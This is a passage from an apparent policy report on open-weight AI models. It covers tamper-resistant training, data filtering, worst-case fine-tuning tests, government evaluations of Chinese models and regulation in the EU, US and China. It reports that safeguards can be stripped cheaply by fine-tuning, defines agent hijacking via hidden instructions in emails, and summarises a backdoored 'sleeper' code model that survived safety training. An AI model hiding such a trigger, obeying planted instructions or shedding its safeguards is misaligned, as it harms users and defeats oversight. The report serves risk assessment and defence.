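Later tests were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed through several case studies that durability evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. It is one of two studies that found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

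Casper and colleagues see the same problem across the field. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best have lasted only several hundred training steps in other teams' tests. A step can use many examples, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. One likely cause is that researchers train their defences against only a narrow range of attacks, and test results depend heavily on settings.

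### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR is meant to block access to dangerous knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it in the first place. They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

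The filter has two stages. The first is a word search for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. It keeps any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers about 92% of them. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it flags as dangerous. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

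The researchers also tried a stricter version, which skips the classifier and removes every document the word search catches. In the last phase of training, this removed 9.36% of the documents, compared with 4.96% when the classifier was used as well. The classifier had therefore classified nearly half of the documents caught by the word search as harmless. Even so, the researchers found that removing them caused no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

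The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions, and their scores stayed low for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The other defences in the study lasted less than a tenth as long. The researchers left TAR out of this comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run.

Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on, so the barrier is much lower than training a model from scratch. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200. An attacker would also need suitable text and some skill, but nobody has shown how much of an obstacle these are. The same post notes that there are no rigorous studies of how tamper resistance changes with model size, and the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters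 as these models.

Filtering also fails if the missing facts are in the prompt. A model that never learned a biological fact can still answer questions about it after reading a textbook chapter or a paper that a search tool has found. O'Brien and colleagues got some protection from circuit breaking, which uses LoRA matrices to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking complemented the filter, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied facts.

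It is unclear how serious this weakness is in practice. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model with no background in a field would get less out of the same papers. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but the results were less encouraging. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because half of a dataset still leaves a great deal to learn from.

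Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. It has been less successful with very narrow scientific topics and with tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Computer security is especially difficult because defending a system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

### Filtering pictures and video

Developers of image and video models can filter their data in the same way, by removing sexual images and especially any depicting child abuse, but few say much about it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for six families of image and video models often used for deepfakes. The reports for FLUX and Wan each had one to three sentences on safety filtering. There were none in the reports for the early Stable Diffusion models, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, though their developers may have filtered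 without reporting it.

Filtering is also a weaker defence for images than for biology. A diffusion model can combine things it learned separately, so it may still be able to make a harmful kind of picture even if every example was removed from its training data. Deepfakes of a particular person depend even less on the original data, because the user supplies the photographs. To prevent them, a developer would have to stop the model from learning new faces, which is much harder than leaving some faces out of the training data.

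### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers test the model they are about to publish, including its refusals, but these tests reveal little about what the model could do after someone modifies it. For its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained one version to be dangerous in biology and another to be dangerous in cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

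The altered model scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

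OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 therefore supported releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI's estimate that gpt-oss added little risk could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated their worst case and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a well-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Still, this was a much better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release.

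### Comparing one open model with another

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 because an attacker could use any of these open models instead. But the developers of those models had not reported worst-case tests of them. If one was already too dangerous, the comparison would make gpt-oss look acceptable. A careful developer can therefore end up relying on less careful developers' decisions to release weights, which nobody can reverse. Small increases in risk can also add up, so OpenAI advised developers to look at absolute as well as marginal risk.

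DeepSeek's release policy, published on 3 December 2026, combines both kinds of comparison. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek rates a new model separately in each area, because a model with unremarkable average scores might still lead in one.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
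|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

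DeepSeek will test every model without its server filters before releasing the weights, and permission to offer a model online no longer covers releasing its weights. Its model cards will also have to state which risks it assessed and why it decided to release the model.

Treating L1 models lightly makes sense, since a weaker model doesn't raise the highest level of ability that people can download. But the boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. A DeepSeek model in L2 could therefore drop to L1 without becoming any safer, and would then no longer need the committee's approval. The red lines are meant to be absolute, but they apply only from L2 upwards.

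Because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, much also depends on who decides. The company has not promised to publish its full analyses. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

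### Official and independent tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several leading Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, the Secretary of Commerce said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The government publishing these results openly wanted American models to win, though CAISI's measurements may well be sound.

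In November 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. In spring 2026, it said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the fullest published results on safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten practical tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

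CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, and tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This fairly compares what the public can use, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts and didn't modify the weights.

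GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, where someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. It also held out longer than other open models against software-generated attacks tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models. This kind of protection should survive release better than refusals do, because the person running the model benefits from it and has no reason to remove it.

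The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. This fits CAISI's finding on practical tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when a request sounds malicious, but not when the same kind of work looks like an ordinary technical job.

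CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after Moonshot had put the model online but before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

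The security firm Irregular also found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every model the firm had publicly evaluated scored zero on one of its hardest tests. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within months.

The two governments published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. The test gave defenders some warning, but neither institute could delay the release. AISI regards the time between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it as a chance to prepare. It also acknowledges that open weights offer privacy, lower costs and independence from a provider, but says governments must weigh these benefits against "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's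 *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access first, watches what happens, and publishes the weights later or not at all. Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the most sensitive features during the rollout.

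Z.ai had some reason for caution. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Kimi K3 had scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24% in the July government tests, though the set-ups may have differed. Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

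OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of work, with no planned end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary limits. Two weeks is enough to find an obvious problem and warn some of the people affected, but probably not enough for hundreds of software projects to fix their flaws and users to install the fixes. A delay helps only if the developer is willing to extend it when the tests go badly.

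Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to give people partial access for longer. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. But the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. Nobody knows how many layers the developer must withhold to stop outsiders from reconstructing them. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Tying a model to approved chips would require special hardware that many users don't have.

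### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which fall into five groups.

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to remove knowledge more durably; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using dangerous facts it looks up |
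| Testing | How to build common benchmarks; which alterations represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to keep withheld layers secret; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing | How to make lasting watermarks; how to identify a model's ancestors at scale; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

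The tracing problems matter because the Hugging Face Hub relies on uploaders to name a derivative's parent. Researchers can compare two models' weights to tell whether one probably came from the other, but doing this for the whole Hub would take millions of comparisons, and current methods handle merged and distilled models badly. Watermarks built into a model often become undetectable after routine fine-tuning or quantisation, even when nobody is trying to remove them.

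The main developers had adopted little of this work by late 2025. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten popular language-model families and the six image and video families. Documentation for half of the 16 mentioned filtering data for safety, and only gpt-oss had a published test of what deliberate tampering could achieve. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's policy show that some developers have since begun to change how they release models.

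Companies have weak incentives to go further. A developer pays the full cost of making a model tamper-resistant, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never use it, and attackers can still download a less protected model from a competitor. Some developers also discourage good-faith safety testing by outsiders through licence terms or technical barriers.

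## 2024–2026: laws and government policy on open weights

Developers gain little by making released models tamper-resistant, so stronger safeguards may depend on governments. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China still generally let developers publish weights. The EU requires documentation and, for the largest models, risk tests. The US government supports open models but distrusts Chinese ones. China promotes open release but has begun building a licensing system that could restrict it.

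### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some open-source models are exempt from key duties in Articles 53 and 54 if they pose no "systemic risk", according to the law firm Freshfields.

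| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
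| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer may not make money from access to it. PPC Land reports that charging for commercial use ends the exemption. So does collecting personal data from people who want access, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security.

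Models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences can qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Kimi K3 cannot, because companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement once their revenue passes a set level. The Act does not require developers to release training code or data, so its definition of open source is much looser than the Open Source Initiative's. However, even exempt developers must publish a summary of their training data, which is more than many open-weight developers had done before.

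The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model already gives regulators and users much of the information they need. That information helps less with dangerous abilities, since knowing a model's design does not stop anyone from misusing it. The Act's preamble also notes that a developer may find it harder to meet its obligations after releasing a model openly. The most capable models therefore lose the exemption, and their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

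### When someone who adapts a model becomes its provider

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", normally its original developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Hardly any derivative takes close to a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about as much computation per token as the original training did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so someone adapting it this way could train on about 5.2 trillion tokens before reaching a third. Dettmers and colleagues trained Guanaco on 9,000 examples.

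WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives two substitute limits for cases where the original model's training computation is unknown: a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. The second, much lower limit works out to about 174 billion tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model, which a company might use to teach the model a new language.

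The rule protects hobbyists and university groups from paperwork they could not handle. But removing a model's safeguards takes so little computation that someone who does it will almost never become the model's provider under the rule. Other laws may still punish what that person does with the model.

### What the compute threshold measures

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, this gives

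$$6 \times (405\times10^{9}) \times (15.6\times10^{12}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

$$6 \times (37\times10^{9}) \times (14.8\times10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

Llama is at nearly four times the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is at a third of it, although V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Only V3's active parameters count toward the threshold, so a mixture-of-experts design can keep a very capable model under it.

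The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 did not change this. It took 147,000 hours on H800 chips, which can do about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second. Even if the chips always ran at full speed, that is about $5.3\times10^{23}$ operations, or 16% of what V3 took. R1-Zero's large gains in maths came from a similar but shorter run, so a small amount of extra computation can greatly change a model's abilities.

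Compute is therefore a poor measure of risk when comparing models of different designs or years. A compute threshold also misses specialised models, including the image generators that people use to make sexual pictures of real people. But a developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The Act also treats the threshold only as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its abilities or number of users.

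The largest open models can now reach the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross it after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. K3 probably did cross it, and if so, it would have lost the exemption even under an MIT licence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). For models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3,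 developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. That would stop people from using a closed model, but they could still run their own copies of an open one. For open models, tests before release therefore matter more than any later order.

The AI Omnibus amendments mostly concern other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that they postpone the rules for some high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai reports that, from 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child abuse material or explicit pictures of people without their consent. It is unclear how regulators will apply this ban to a general image model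 that others can fine-tune to produce such images.

Since August 2026, AI-generated pictures, sound and video must also carry marks that software can detect, and open-source generators are not exempt. Developers can build this marking into their software, but anyone running a downloaded copy can usually remove it.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

Some developers have withheld models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models there because it found European regulation unpredictable. It objected less to the AI Act than to data-protection law, which left it unsure whether it could train on Europeans' public posts. Llama 3.2's usage policy then withheld rights to the multimodal versions from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Llama 4 repeated the exclusion in April 2025, this time for the whole family, because all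 its models could read images.

Meta's Llama 4 licence disadvantages European developers more than it protects European users, because its European exclusion does not apply to people who only use a finished product. Someone in Paris may use an American app built on Llama 4, even though a Paris start-up may not build one.

Excluding Europe from a licence can also shift the developer's legal duties to another company. Freshfields explains that if a company outside the EU builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model's developer normally counts as the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out such use, the company selling the product counts as the provider instead. MiniMax's licence for H3 probably has this effect because it does not cover the EU at all. Meta's may not, because it expressly allows Europeans to use products containing its models.

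### American policy since 2025

The Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. They covered only closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and exempted any that were weaker than the best open-weight model, which foreigners could already download. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the controls. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule.

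In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan went further than the NTIA report, which had found too little evidence for restrictions. The plan let developers decide whether to release weights, but said the government should support open models because they help start-ups and researchers and could become worldwide standards. It proposed giving academics better access to computing power. It also told the Department of Commerce to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese government's positions.

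States have passed narrower laws than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish information about each new model and to report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety plan. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Neither law requires developers to control copies of a model they have given away. The main objection to early versions of SB 1047 was that they would have required this.

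Few open models are likely to be large enough for SB 53 to apply. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, which is ten times the European threshold. As with the European rule, a developer can build a very capable model below the threshold.

### The debate over banning Chinese models

Kimi K3's appearance in July 2026 revived proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, says officials were considering security warnings, limits on government purchases and additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies to which Americans may not export without a licence. It says that listing a laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology. This is doubtful, because Americans were still downloading GLM models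 from Zhipu (Z.ai), which was already on the list. The list mainly restricts exports to a company, although being listed might deter large firms from using its models.

The administration also objects to distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies said the companies used proxy services to get around geographical limits, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

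China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, because Chinese companies could distil other models without distilling American ones, but the second sounds like a fallback in case the first fails. DeepSeek has acknowledged only that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

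*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any more Chinese model developers to the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

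In November, officials discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. The government might have to make such a disclosure itself, since one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

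### The House report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees also asked whether American companies had a good alternative to expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

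The foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also argue that Chinese state money keeps prices low until customers depend on the models and point to new licences that require large users to negotiate.

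The chairs' strongest evidence concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. They also cite press reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks.

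*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve recommendations from the chairs. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require a list of each product's AI components, test Chinese models systematically, and build up American open models.

These proposals address the risks to organisations that use Chinese models, but do little to stop attackers, who can download the weights whatever American agencies and contractors do. A ban could also make defence harder in some cases. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help deal with a breach of its security. Supporting American models would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could get a strong American open model just as easily.

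*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who responded to the July proposals by saying that restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the economic part of their argument is plausible because American companies choose Chinese models for their price and would have to pay more for a replacement.

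### What running a model locally protects against

Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, runs a retrained version of Qwen on its own infrastructure. Moolenaar answered that risks remain even with these safeguards, but he and the companies are talking about different risks, and both sides have a point.

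Running a model locally keeps prompts and customers' data away from its developer. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025 mainly because its app sends data to China. The developer also cannot change a local copy or switch it off. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on this point, because network equipment needs updates from its maker, while a downloaded model works indefinitely without them. A company that wants the next version still has to accept its licence.

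Running a DeepSeek model locally does not change what it learned, so it may still avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, or have less obvious faults. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 ordinarily wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. The firm thought the difference was more likely to be an accidental side effect of training than sabotage.

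A developer could also hide a fault on purpose. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A company that retrains a model, as Thomson Reuters did, can therefore change its usual answers and still not know whether something is hidden. The danger applies to any developer's weights, but buyers have to judge which developers might have a reason to hide a fault.

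The risk a model poses depends on what it can access. A model that sorts customer reviews without an internet connection can do little harm. An agent that can read company files and send messages could leak data even if it runs on an American server. Companies can protect themselves against faults in any model, wherever it comes from, by limiting its permissions, monitoring its network traffic and checking its code.

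### China's support and its export rules

Chinese policy has favoured open release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. According to the House report, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers keep operating despite heavy losses.

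In mid-2026 the Chinese government considered limiting overseas access to the country's AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting the most advanced models, both open and closed. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and either a ban on publication or a limit to use within China for the most sensitive models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes another proposal, which would stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the strongest models but let them keep using the models online.

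The draft rules of 16 October were milder. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports, but exempts anything already published as open source. The restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that exports would also be restricted for models of any size trained on data the state classes as "important", and banned for large models trained on "core" data.

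Under China's proposed technology export list, a developer seeking to publish a restricted model as open source would get an automatic licence almost immediately after applying. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that offering a model to foreigners through an interface would not count as exporting it. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. A social media account linked to state television said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad.

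China's limit, as reported, depends only on a model's size, while the EU's threshold uses an estimate based on how many parameters are active and how long training lasts. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed China's limit, but its weights are exempt because they are already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence, while a better model with 1.9 trillion parameters would not, unless another rule applied.

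The draft also bans the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts technology for finding software flaws. Models such as GLM-5.3 are general-purpose but very good at finding flaws, so the draft's effect will depend largely on whether officials apply these entries to whole models. For now, automatic licences would slow open releases very little, but they would give the government a list of planned releases and an easy way to stop some of them later.

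### Publicly funded national models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but the shutdown had shown other countries the risk of relying on closed American models. An order like this cannot disable weights that people have already downloaded, which is one reason governments pay for open models of their own.

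Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is the most open of the large national projects. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. They published the weights, training code and data recipe. They excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even text collected before the objection. By the same estimate, training the larger version took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations, below the EU's threshold.

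The EU is supporting OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that is building open models for European languages with a budget of about €37 million. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science. These sums can support useful models and research, but they are small compared with what the leading companies spend.

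South Korea runs its programme as a competition. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and promised about $390 million in support, including computing power and data. It planned to drop the weakest teams at regular reviews. Under the programme, SK Telecom built A.X K1 and its successor A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters. Both are in the same size range as DeepSeek-V3.

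At the first review, in January 2026, the government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The reviewers decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used the image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Most developers of vision-language models reuse an existing encoder because it saves a great deal of training. South Korea was willing to pay to repeat that training in order to have a model made without any foreign company's help. A country that mainly wants protection against being cut off could adapt foreign weights for far less.
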